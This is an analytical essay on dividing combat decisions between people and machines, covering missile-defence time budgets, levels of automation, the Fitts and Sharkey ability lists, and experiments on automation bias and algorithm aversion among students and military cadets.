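# Human and machine strengths in combat decisions, and who should control what

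## Combat decisions, their time limits and the division of work between people and machines

Modern armed forces divide combat work between people and computers. A warship's computer tracks incoming missiles and, in some modes, fires at them without an order. In a headquarters, software sorts surveillance data and proposes targets, which an officer approves or rejects. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines.

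The usual argument for a given division of work between people and machines is that each is better at some things. Computers are fast and can follow many objects at once, while people are better at doubting their own conclusions, understanding other people and coping with situations nobody planned for. The argument goes back at least to the Fitts list, a 1951 table of what people and machines each do better, and some militaries have adopted it as policy. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, quotes a 2018 British Ministry of Defence paper whose guide to automating tasks is "what humans are best and what machines are best at". If people and computers really are good at different things, which of them should make a given combat decision depends a lot on how long the decision can wait.

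### Three time scales

In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) explain the time limits behind the Ship Self-Defense System, which their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University helped build for US Navy carriers and amphibious ships. The Earth's curve hides a sea-skimming missile until it is about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) from the ship. A missile flying at half a nautical mile per second hits 20 seconds after it appears. A person typically needs 15 seconds to decide whether to fire, so the designers concluded that the computer must be able to fire on its own.

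Crews in combat have since had to act on the same time scale. Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* quotes the commander of an American destroyer that fought off Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024. The commander told reporters that against anti-ship ballistic missiles, the crew had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. This is an estimate given to the press, and it concerns missiles that fall from high up rather than skim the waves, but it is close to the engineers' figure.

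Approving a target on land can take anything from minutes to days. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls targeting deliberate when there is time to add the target to a plan such as the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft, and dynamic when staff find the target too late for that. Aircraft can strike within minutes of the information arriving, according to *The Tasking Cycle*, another Air Force doctrine text. It says some commanders mistakenly believe they must send in a request 72 to 96 hours ahead.

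Planning is slower than missile defence, though often quicker than the longest target approvals. During a battle, a headquarters usually has minutes to hours to draft a course of action (a proposed plan for solving a military problem). Campaign planning can run for months. Unlike a shot, a plan can be reviewed and discarded before anyone acts on it.

### A time budget for missile defence

Some simple arithmetic shows where human attention runs out. The figures are an illustration and describe no particular ship or missile.

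If a radar detects a missile 27 km away, the missile arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 30 seconds at 900 metres per second. If six missiles come in together and one officer spends ten seconds on each in turn, the officer needs 60 seconds. That leaves 30 seconds to spare against the slower missiles, but against the faster ones the officer has time for only three before they all arrive.

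One officer can handle at most *d*/(*vt*) missiles, where *d* is a missile's distance when first detected, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time the officer needs for each one. At ten seconds each, that gives nine slow missiles or three fast ones, but ten seconds is optimistic. At the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allow, six missiles use up the whole 90 seconds of the slow case. This calculation also leaves out the time a radar needs to confirm a detection and an interceptor needs to fly out. A navy could assign more officers or let one officer approve a response to the whole raid at once, but the second option saves time only because nobody checks each missile.

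Delay can reduce a ship's chance of survival even when there is still time to fire, because a ship rarely relies on a single shot. If each shot independently works with probability *P*ₑ and the ship has time for *M* shots at a missile, the chance of stopping that missile is 1 − (1 − *P*ₑ)ᴹ. Prengaman and colleagues raise this to the power *N* to get the chance of stopping all *N* missiles in a raid. If there are six missiles and each shot works 80% of the time, the ship stops the whole raid about 95% of the time with three shots per missile, 78% with two and 26% with one. An officer who approves every launch before impact may still lose the ship if the approvals use up the time for the second and third shots.

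So the case for automatic fire in this setting is strong, but the designers acknowledge that the computer may fire at the wrong thing, with little or no time for anyone to stop it. They set an acceptable rate for each kind of mistake, with stricter limits for mistakes that have worse consequences. The system may give operators one false alert a day. A false automatic missile launch must be a hundred times rarer than a false recommendation to fire (the actual rates are classified).

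The ship's officers still make a decision, but they make it hours or days before a target appears. They approve "doctrine statements", which set the conditions under which the system may engage a class of objects in a given sector around the ship. In one example, the system is authorised to fire two missiles automatically at an unidentified aircraft or missile on radar that moves at 500 knots or more. Officers can add limits on altitude and on how close the object will pass, and they can choose a more or less sensitive response. These choices matter because an airliner with a strong tailwind can exceed 500 knots over the ground.

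To control the error rates, the system estimates only how likely it is that a radar track corresponds to no real object, for instance because of clutter or jamming. The rates don't cover misidentification, so even a very good track of a friendly aircraft can lead to an attack on it. Prengaman and colleagues treat identification as a separate and "very serious" problem, most acute near coasts with heavy traffic.

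### Supervisory control and the ten levels of automation

The officers in this arrangement exercise supervisory control, which means they direct and monitor a computer that carries out the task. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe the job as starting, watching and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The computer has its own sensors and means of acting, and the person steps in from time to time. In line with the doctrine statements, they warn that such a system takes manual control away from people but still depends on their decisions, and so remains open to their errors.

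How much the person does can vary greatly. The standard scale has ten levels of automation and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives the version that engineers commonly use, paraphrased below.

| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
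|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or finds another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a short delay unless someone objects | Can veto in that time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
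| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Has no part |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters greatly for weapons, because at level 6 the weapon fires if the person does nothing, whereas at level 5 it does not. Military writers use shorter labels for roughly the same step. A person "in the loop" has to authorise the use of force, a person "on the loop" supervises and may have a short time to veto it, and a system with people "off the loop" selects and attacks targets without them.

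Neither set of labels shows whether the person has time to think. An officer who needs 15 seconds to judge a missile but has only five to object has a formal veto without enough time to decide whether to use it. Level 5 has the same weakness when approvals come quickly enough. Bode argues that a person at the end of such a process can appear to be in control while having little effect on the outcome.

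Cummings reports another complaint, that the scale assigns each task to either the person or the computer and leaves little room for the two to work together. In one of the article's examples, an airliner lost its engines over New York in 2009. The captain judged that it could not reach an airport and chose to land on the Hudson River, while the flight computer trimmed the aircraft and worked out the best gliding speed, which pilots find hard to hold by hand. It would be odd to give that landing a single number from one to ten. Cummings still defends the scale as a way for engineers to discuss designs, and notes that its makers never meant it as a strict rule.

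### Four stages of a decision

Cummings describes a simplified model in which a decision has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the ten levels of automation can apply to each stage separately, so a system may be highly automated in analysis but barely automated in deciding.

A ship's defences in automatic mode sit high on the scale at all four stages. In target approval with a decision-support system (software that analyses data and recommends options to a person who decides), the level varies by stage. Sensors gather the data and software searches it for patterns, both with little human involvement. An officer then approves or refuses the target, at level 4 or 5, and a crew or a guided weapon carries out any approved strike.

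It is true that a human decided on such a strike, but saying so may mislead, because the officer chose from what the software had put forward and probably never saw what it had passed over. Bode notes that these systems can search far more data than any staff could read, but that their output lacks the context people usually need to make sense of human behaviour. If the analysis has already labelled a man with a truck a suspected fighter, approval at the third stage does little to correct the label unless the officer has the time and some independent information to question it.

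### Legal judgement and two kinds of reasoning

Two rules of the law of war apply to these choices. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the military gain.

A missile on its way to a warship raises few problems under either rule, since it is plainly military and carries nobody. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, proposes a five-level scale of human control over weapons in a paper in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). He allows that fast defences against missiles and shells may be acceptable because they work in orderly, uncluttered surroundings with very little risk to civilians, and because people watch them constantly and can shut them down. The surroundings are not always so orderly. Prengaman and colleagues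 describe a sea trial in which a layer of air just above the water trapped the radar beam, so that echoes from several hundred miles off appeared to come from close by. Such layers are common near coasts in the middle latitudes. The system coped with the false echoes, but in heavy civilian traffic near a coast, Sharkey's argument would count against leaving it in automatic mode.

Approving a target on land involves both rules. Sharkey argues that proportionality calls for an experienced commander who can weigh civilian lives against military advantage and examine the reasons for a choice before making it, and that "these are not strengths of computing". That was a fair description of computers in 2014, but today's AI systems can produce arguments about proportionality, so researchers can now test whether they reason well about it.

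Sharkey calls what the commander does deliberative reasoning, which is slow, effortful thought that compares options and looks for mistakes. Most human action relies on quicker processes. Cummings, following the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, describes skills that become automatic with training, such as holding an aircraft level, and contrasts them with building a plan from a mental model of the situation. Quick decisions can still be sound, since experts who have met many different emergencies can often assess a new one without working through every option. The American commander in the Red Sea said that the crew's actions "came very instinctual" and followed pre-planned responses. With nine to 20 seconds available, the comparison is between automatic fire and a trained human reflex, and the careful weighing that people are supposed to be good at has to happen beforehand.

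### Kinds of evidence

Claims about what people and machines do best rest on several kinds of evidence. The oldest are lists by experts, which record informed opinion about people and machines in general and become outdated as machines improve. The other kinds are laboratory experiments, military trials, surveys of soldiers, investigations of accidents and reports from wars.

Four decades ago, Sheridan and Hennessy described the trade-offs between three research methods. Researchers can watch real operations, but they cannot control what happens. They can build large simulations, but these are expensive and need trained operators. They can also set small laboratory tasks, but these may leave out the conditions that matter. Sheridan and Hennessy recommended moving back and forth between all three, because one method alone would give neither affordable answers nor principles that a designer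 could trust.

War makes human and machine decisions harder to study. Experimenters can measure how often volunteers accept bad advice from a computer, but no lives are at risk in the laboratory. Soldiers who say in a survey that they would overrule a machine may not do so under fire. Investigators can reconstruct a wrongful shootdown second by second, but the same crew may have made the right call with the same equipment many times without anyone writing a report. Most accounts from current wars come from people with a stake in how well the systems appear to perform.

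Live firings were too rare and costly for the ship-defence programme to directly measure the chance of stopping a raid, so its engineers also recorded reaction times and false alarms on days when nothing was fired. In the 1997 operational test, the testers used only subsonic targets because the ship had its full crew aboard. They ran the supersonic tests later on a special test ship, with nobody on board and the system in fully automatic mode.

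## Expert lists of what people and computers do best

The Fitts list began in civil aviation. The Air Navigation Development Board, which planned equipment for American air traffic control, paid ten psychologists to draw up a research programme, and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited the result. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) took up the division of work between people and machines early on, because people who decide to build a machine for a task have usually already decided that a machine will do it better. They considered four designs, from a fully automatic system to one in which people made the decisions with the help of better displays and computers. To choose among them, they made a general comparison of people and machines in eleven statements.

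Six of the statements favour people. People can detect very faint sound and light, such as the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. They perceive patterns, so they recognise their own car when it is dusty, badly lit or at an odd angle. They improvise, whereas a machine tries only the solutions its designer planned for. They store a great deal of information for years and recall the relevant part when they need it. They reason inductively, deriving a general principle from many observations, as Einstein did. They exercise judgement by drawing on past experiences that resemble the present case without quite matching it.

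The other five favour machines. A machine responds quickly and applies force smoothly. In one flight experiment, human pilots were blindfolded and then shown their instruments, and they took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft. Machines also do routine work without getting bored, hold information briefly and then erase it completely, reason deductively (which includes arithmetic), and do many things at once. A person is "essentially a one-channel computer" who can work on only one demanding problem at a time.

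Many readers know the list from later, rearranged versions. The one Cummings prints compares people and machines on eight attributes, including speed, consistency, information capacity, memory and sensing. At least one of its claims, that machines are poor at correcting errors, is not among the eleven in the 1951 list.

Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of their statements were "little better than informed opinions". They compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They were much more confident that people make poor monitors. Someone who watches an automatic system for hours gets bored and inattentive, and can take over in an emergency only if they already understand the traffic. They therefore wanted machines to monitor people, so that no pilot or controller could put two aircraft in the same block of space.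 The chairman of the committee that oversaw the work expected readers to dispute this. If Fitts and colleagues were right, a person who supervises an automatic weapon, or is "on the loop", has one of the jobs that people do worst.

Fitts and colleagues were less sure about overload. Automatic telephone exchanges had collapsed completely in disasters, and people who knew the system thought human operators would have got at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues doubted that this was true of all machines. In the earlier example of a missile raid, the officer runs out of capacity first.

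### Sharkey's table for weapons

In March 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons, with government experts from 21 countries. Noel Sharkey gave them a table of differing skills with these twelve entries.

| Computers are better at | People are better at |
|---|---|
| Calculating | Deliberative reasoning |
| Searching large sets of data | Perceiving patterns |
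| Responding quickly to control tasks | Metacognition (thinking about thinking) |
| Doing repetitive routine tasks simultaneously | Inductive reasoning |
| Carrying out several complex tasks | Applying varied experience to new tasks |
| Sorting data | Exercising meaningful judgement |

The human list includes pattern perception, induction and judgement, as it did in 1951. It no longer includes keen senses and long memory, and it adds metacognition, which researchers have since tested in both people and AI.

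Sharkey wanted weapons to combine the strengths of people and computers, with a person in charge of targeting. He argued partly that many targeting decisions are subjective. No instrument measures how much civilian harm destroying a bridge would justify, and two experienced commanders may agree on every fact and still disagree about this. Programmers then have no agreed right answers to build in or test against. For the same reason, nobody can show that commanders decide such cases better. Subjectivity seems to me a better reason to make a person responsible for the decision than to expect that person to be more accurate.

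Sharkey also argued that war keeps producing unforeseen situations, too many for any test programme to cover and perhaps infinitely many. Opponents create new ones on purpose. An autonomous weapon may surprise a clever enemy at first, but the enemy will then study it and trick it into striking the wrong things. Automatic target recognition at the time worked only on military objects in uncluttered places, such as tanks in a desert or ships at sea.

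Sharkey added that a person in the control loop can notice when a computer is behaving strangely and step in. Fitts and colleagues told engineers not to count on this ability. Sharkey partly accepts the problem, since he also warned the meeting that some systems ask people to work in ways that do not suit human psychology.

According to Sharkey's later *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, stress or a rushed decision easily disrupts deliberation. Fast, automatic thinking then builds a confident story from whatever is in view, so an observer can mistake men loading rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. The human strengths in the table therefore require time to think, which is why Sharkey's five levels of control depend largely on time for deliberation. Ronald Arkin, another roboticist at the Geneva meeting, thought machines should be compared with soldiers as they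 really behave, whose record he called dismal.

### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

A list has one entry for "perceiving patterns", whether the pattern is a ship on an empty sea or a gunman in a market. Cummings's 2014 framework accounts for such differences in circumstances. One axis of her diagram runs from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise. The first three categories are Rasmussen's, and Cummings added expertise. The other axis is uncertainty, which rises when information is missing or degraded, or when many variables are unknown. Computers are stronger at the low end of both axes and people at the high end.

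She assigns skill-based tasks to machines because these tasks rely on feedback loops. A pilot compares what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing and adjusts the controls to reduce the difference. An autopilot does the same, but it corrects in microseconds, while a person's nerves and muscles take about half a second. The autopilot also does not tire, whereas people struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

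The loop works only if its sensors work well. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure an aircraft's motion very reliably, so computers fly well. Following a traffic officer's hand signals is also a skill, one that takes drivers little thought, but in 2014 it was extremely hard for a driverless car because computer vision was poor. So Cummings would automate a skill only where uncertainty is low and the sensors are good.

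An invented case shows how the framework divides a military task. A drone crew is watching over a supply convoy.

Keeping the drone in its orbit and the camera on the leading truck is a matter of skill, and the autopilot should do it. If the enemy jams the satellite signal the drone uses to find its position, uncertainty rises and the same task may need a person.

Next, fuel runs low and a storm closes the planned route home. The crew has procedures for this, so it is rule-based work. Software can follow a procedure more consistently than any crew and calculate a new route faster. But it can pick the wrong procedure if a sensor reading is inaccurate, and its route accounts only for the variables its designers included, which may not cover an anti-aircraft gun that arrived that morning. Cummings sees rule-based work as a possible candidate for automation if the rules are well tested, and as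 a good place for people and software to share the job.

Then a pickup stops ahead of the convoy and two men unload something at the roadside. The crew has no procedure for working out what they are doing. To judge whether the men are changing a tyre or laying a bomb, the crew needs knowledge, in the form of a mental model of this road and the people who use it. A computer can help by finding and filtering last week's video of the same spot.

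Finally, the video link starts to fail and the convoy reports shots from the opposite side. An officer who has been through many ambushes and false alarms may quickly decide to turn the convoy round. Cummings calls this expertise, and it takes more than hours on the job. A pilot who has handled many failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same thousands of hours without incident. For decisions that need expertise, she rates human reasoning as superior, with the computer as a teammate.

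The teammate idea has some experimental support. In a search task that Cummings describes, one operator controlled several robots, and letting the operator coach the automation gave results up to 50% better than leaving the automation alone. Cummings (2017) applied the framework to warfare in a paper for Chatham House, a British think tank, and again concluded that computers can be better at some skill- and rule-based tasks, while people are better at decisions that need judgement under significant uncertainty.

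However, the diagram plots no data and its axes have no units. Cummings recommends it because it gets engineering students to ask about sensors and uncertainty before they automate something. She chose where the human part of the scale begins based on her view of the machines of 2014, and wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now".

### Which entries have aged

The table below merges the two lists and gives my assessment of each entry as of late 2026.

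| Ability | Whose strength, and in which list | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick response, smooth force | Machines, both (force only in 1951) | Holds |
| Routine, repetitive work | Machines, both | Holds for fixed programs, less so for systems that learn |
| Brief storage, complete erasure | Machines, 1951 | Holds |
| Deduction and calculation | Machines, both (Sharkey has only calculation) | Holds |
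| Many tasks at once | Machines, both | Holds |
| Searching data; sorting data | Machines, Sharkey | Holds |
| Detecting faint light or sound | People, 1951 | Aged |
| Long storage and selective recall | People, 1951 | Aged |
| Perceiving patterns | People, both | Aged, with doubts about deliberate deception |
| Inductive reasoning | People, both | Aged |
| Improvising, flexible procedures | People, 1951 | Partly aged |
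| Applying varied experience to new tasks | People, Sharkey | Partly aged |
| Deliberative reasoning | People, Sharkey | Partly aged |
| Metacognition | People, Sharkey | Open |
| Judgement | People, both | Open |

The machine entries have mostly held up, except for consistency, which Fitts and colleagues ascribed to machines that followed a fixed routine. A speaker at the Geneva meeting pointed out that robots become less predictable as they get more power to decide, and a language model may give different answers to the same question.

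People lost their advantage in sensing and memory early. Sheridan's textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, calls the list "obviously out of date" because modern sensors and computers outperform people in several categories.

Pattern perception was already a doubtful human strength when Sharkey put it in his table, since programs had beaten people on some face-recognition tests by 2009. Programs were still weak at other kinds of vision. Cummings cites one that learned to recognise objects such as cats from unlabelled images with only 15.8% accuracy, which was a large improvement on earlier work. Today a general-purpose AI model can describe an unfamiliar photograph in detail.

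Deception is a separate problem. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings describes a stop sign that a vision program misread as a speed-limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it. Programs have improved a great deal since, but good scores on ordinary photographs do not show how well a program will perform against an enemy who is looking for a disguise that works.

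Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could do induction. Machine learning is induction in their sense, because an algorithm derives a general rule from many examples and applies it to new cases. Language models can also pick up a new rule from a few examples in a single request. The distinction between fitting a pattern to data and doing something grander, as Einstein did, is harder to defend now that AI systems also produce original research.

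The "partly aged" entries are a matter of degree. AI agents make plans, revise plans that fail, and take on tasks that nobody designed them for. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review written with nuclear reactors in mind, concludes that AI now offers flexibility that early designers did not envision and in some cases rivals or exceeds people at tasks once thought uniquely human.

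The same review, by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still lists judgement as a human strength. Nearly all the papers it covers on keeping people involved would leave decisions to them. This shows what specialists believe, but the papers go back to the 1980s and many predate current AI. Judgement, which Fitts and colleagues called a "nebulous ability", is also hard to define and test, so it can stay on these lists indefinitely.

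Fitts himself argued in 1962 that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably build a machine from that model. On that view, some functions are in the human column only because nobody has yet explained how people perform them.

### Are people and machines interchangeable parts?

Some critics reject such lists even when the entries are correct. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, a title that plays on "men are better at, machines are better at", Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that the lists assume substitution, the idea that a machine can take over one of a person's tasks without changing the rest of the work. In practice, automation changes the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

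Suppose an army has software watch drone video and alert an officer when something looks wrong. The list supports this, because machines don't get bored and officers have judgement. But the analysts who watched one street for weeks knew who usually parked there and when the shops opened. Once they stop watching, the officer has no one to ask, and must judge the alert without the context that was supposed to make human judgement valuable.

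*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating industrial plants can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them, including where designers leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the founders of human engineering for aiming from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they compared people with.

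Much of this criticism applies more to the list than to the 1951 report. Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand. They wanted human tasks to be active and interesting so that people would stay alert and keep up with events. The foreword also includes a reviewer's warning against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour. Engineers who copied out the eleven statements omitted these points.

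Defenders of the list also say that critics mistake a rough theory for a design manual. The theory is simple, covers both physical and mental work, and describes fairly well how engineers have divided that work, with machines gathering data and holding the course while people diagnose and plan. More detailed models often fit only one system, and many have been tried only in the laboratory. Advice to make people and machines good partners does not help a designer decide whether to automate a particular task. Sheridan's textbook reports that specialists have held several international meetings without agreeing on a replacement. Few of the 123 publications that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed mention the list by name, but its division of work appears throughout them.

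I think this explains why the list has lasted, but it is a weaker reason to use it. Engineers may have divided work as the list suggests because they learned the list, and a common division can still be a bad one. Fitts later had doubts too, and in 1962 called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading. The complaint that the list is old is easier to answer, because a designer can update the entries and still give each task to whichever side does it better. That requires comparing people with current machines in the conditions of the task. Even an accurate comparison would not answer Dekker and Woods's objection, because it would describe the work as it was before the machine was introduced.

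### What expert opinion can and cannot show

Every entry in these lists makes a claim about people and a claim about machines, and experts have been much more accurate about people. Human reaction times and attention have hardly changed since 1951, so the entries based on human limits still hold. The warning about monitoring also holds, and Cummings describes later research on sustained attention as "quite clear". The entries that became outdated were based on what engineers had not yet built. A military planner therefore has more reason to trust experts on where people will fail than on what machines will never do.

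Expert opinion may be right that people exercise judgement, but it cannot show how often a tired officer misjudges a target, how much officers differ, or whether a computer would have made fewer mistakes. Fitts and colleagues knew this and, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out, called for a research programme to produce the missing data. They suggested starting with existing records from power stations, military lookout posts, and telephone exchanges in wartime or floods.

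*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct but narrow test in which 26 people worked with a robot on an abstract blending task, trying four ways of dividing control over position and force. People overblended significantly less when they controlled position and the robot controlled force than when the roles were reversed, which fits the 1951 entry on smooth, precise force. Participants also found that arrangement less frustrating. But they gave their second-highest acceptance rating to the arrangement in which the robot controlled both and they only supervised, which a list of abilities would not have predicted.

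## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

If people and computers are good at different things, a person who checks a computer's advice should do better than either would alone. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s and found that people make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own judgement. Having a person check the machine's advice helps only if that person makes few enough mistakes of both kinds.

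### Cockpit gauges, cruise missiles and drones

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told the students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

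Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without it overlooked 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students underestimated the aid's reliability (they guessed about 82%, and the true figure was 94%), so excessive trust in it does not explain why they followed wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors.

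Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because the aid prevented more mistakes than it caused. Such an aid is worth using if all mistakes are equally serious, but it may not be for a weapon, where following a single wrong instruction could kill people.

Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error, though the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve and so could not always watch the screen. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help, nor did telling students that they must verify everything. Teaching them about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but they overlooked as many events as before.

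In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested computer advice for operators of a Tomahawk cruise missile that was still in development. The US Navy wanted operators to be able to redirect the missiles in flight, with up to 128 in a single strike. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert. In the test, 64 students chose among three missiles using a printed table, once with a computer's ranking and once without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong, because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

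The ranking made students faster whether it was right or wrong. It did not make them more accurate overall, and they chose the right missile significantly less often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Some of that drop may have come from an extra fact that the students with the wrong ranking had to weigh. Cummings and Guerlain thought the risk of bias was serious enough to change the design. In the next prototype, the computer did the laborious search through fuel, warheads and timing to find which missiles could reach the target, then showed them all without ranking them.

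A third experiment tested level 6 on the automation scale, where a weapon fires unless someone objects. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones. For three of them, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself after giving up to 30 seconds' warning. These three seemed to follow current events best, but they destroyed more cancelled targets than people using the two intermediate designs. Cummings and Mitchell attributed this to automation bias. The evidence for that is weak because the differences between designs were not statistically significant, and people with the most basic display, a plain text table with no automatic firing, also destroyed more cancelled targets than the two intermediate groups.

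Workload had a clearer effect. Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. In the busy sessions, people whose display predicted future bottlenecks and recommended ways round them scored lowest. They spent so much effort rearranging their schedules that they neglected what was happening at the time.

### Cadets and civilians at West Point

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending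 the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

Both groups had to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden. After a participant answered, an adviser gave its own answer, and the participant could keep or change theirs. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read that it was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and its answer was right or wrong at random. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

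Kahn and colleagues measured the two kinds of mistake using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials (20 out of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 out of 1,592). A statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI gives higher rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

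The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they have different denominators. Judging by the trial counts, the first pair covers every easy round with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The second pair, from the model, covers only rounds with wrong advice. In those rounds, cadets followed the advice about one time in 12 and civilians nearly one time in five. Even these figures understate how persuasive the advice was, because people who had already picked the wrong answer could not switch to it.

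Cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not protect them from aversion. However, they counted every failure to switch as a rejection, which seems to include cases where the participant's first answer was already correct. Since the advice was right about half the time, 45% of all trials is roughly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. A rate that high is more plausible if most participants already agreed with the advice than if they refused a correction they needed. Cadets also scored 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, so more of them probably agreed from the start, and the similar percentages may hide a real difference between the groups. The experiment therefore provides little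 evidence about aversion, though it is informative about automation bias.

Cadets switched more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it said the adviser was still in testing (4.6%), and they made almost no distinction between AI and human advisers. Among the comparable civilians, neither description made a significant difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behavior as good calibration, meaning that their confidence in a source matched how often it was right. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment the description didn't indicate accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases.

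It is not clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their model gives the idea little support, since people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men, and all were volunteers from one American academy, where 45% of those invited took part.

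The civilian data also date from 2022, three years before the cadets took the test. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is a fair point about skill at the task, but people's willingness to believe an AI may have changed a good deal once chatbots became common. Testing a new group of civilians would show whether it has.

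The experiment could not test whether people miss events that the software fails to flag, as Skitka's students did, because participants could change their answers only when they received advice. A staff officer who relies on software to flag suspicious movements risks making this error.

### When people cannot check the advice

In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants watched eight images flash past, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them half the time, at random.

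People reversed their answers in 58% of the cases where the machine's advice contradicted them. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, little better than chance.

The participants showed some discernment. The published percentages imply that, when the robot disagreed, people gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident initially. But because people were usually right and the robot disagreed at random, most of its objections were wrong, and people's modest ability to tell good objections from bad ones was not enough to prevent a drop in accuracy.

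Wrong advice misled people far more often in Holbrook's experiment than in the West Point experiment. A talking robot may be more persuasive than a line of text, but the most obvious of several differences is that the cadets and civilians could look at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer who receives a software label for a building, with no separate source of information about it, is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

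Advice can also change judgements that have no agreed right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a command simulation with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war and chose among five options, ranging from saving all the civilians to saving all the soldiers. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, 49% of those with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

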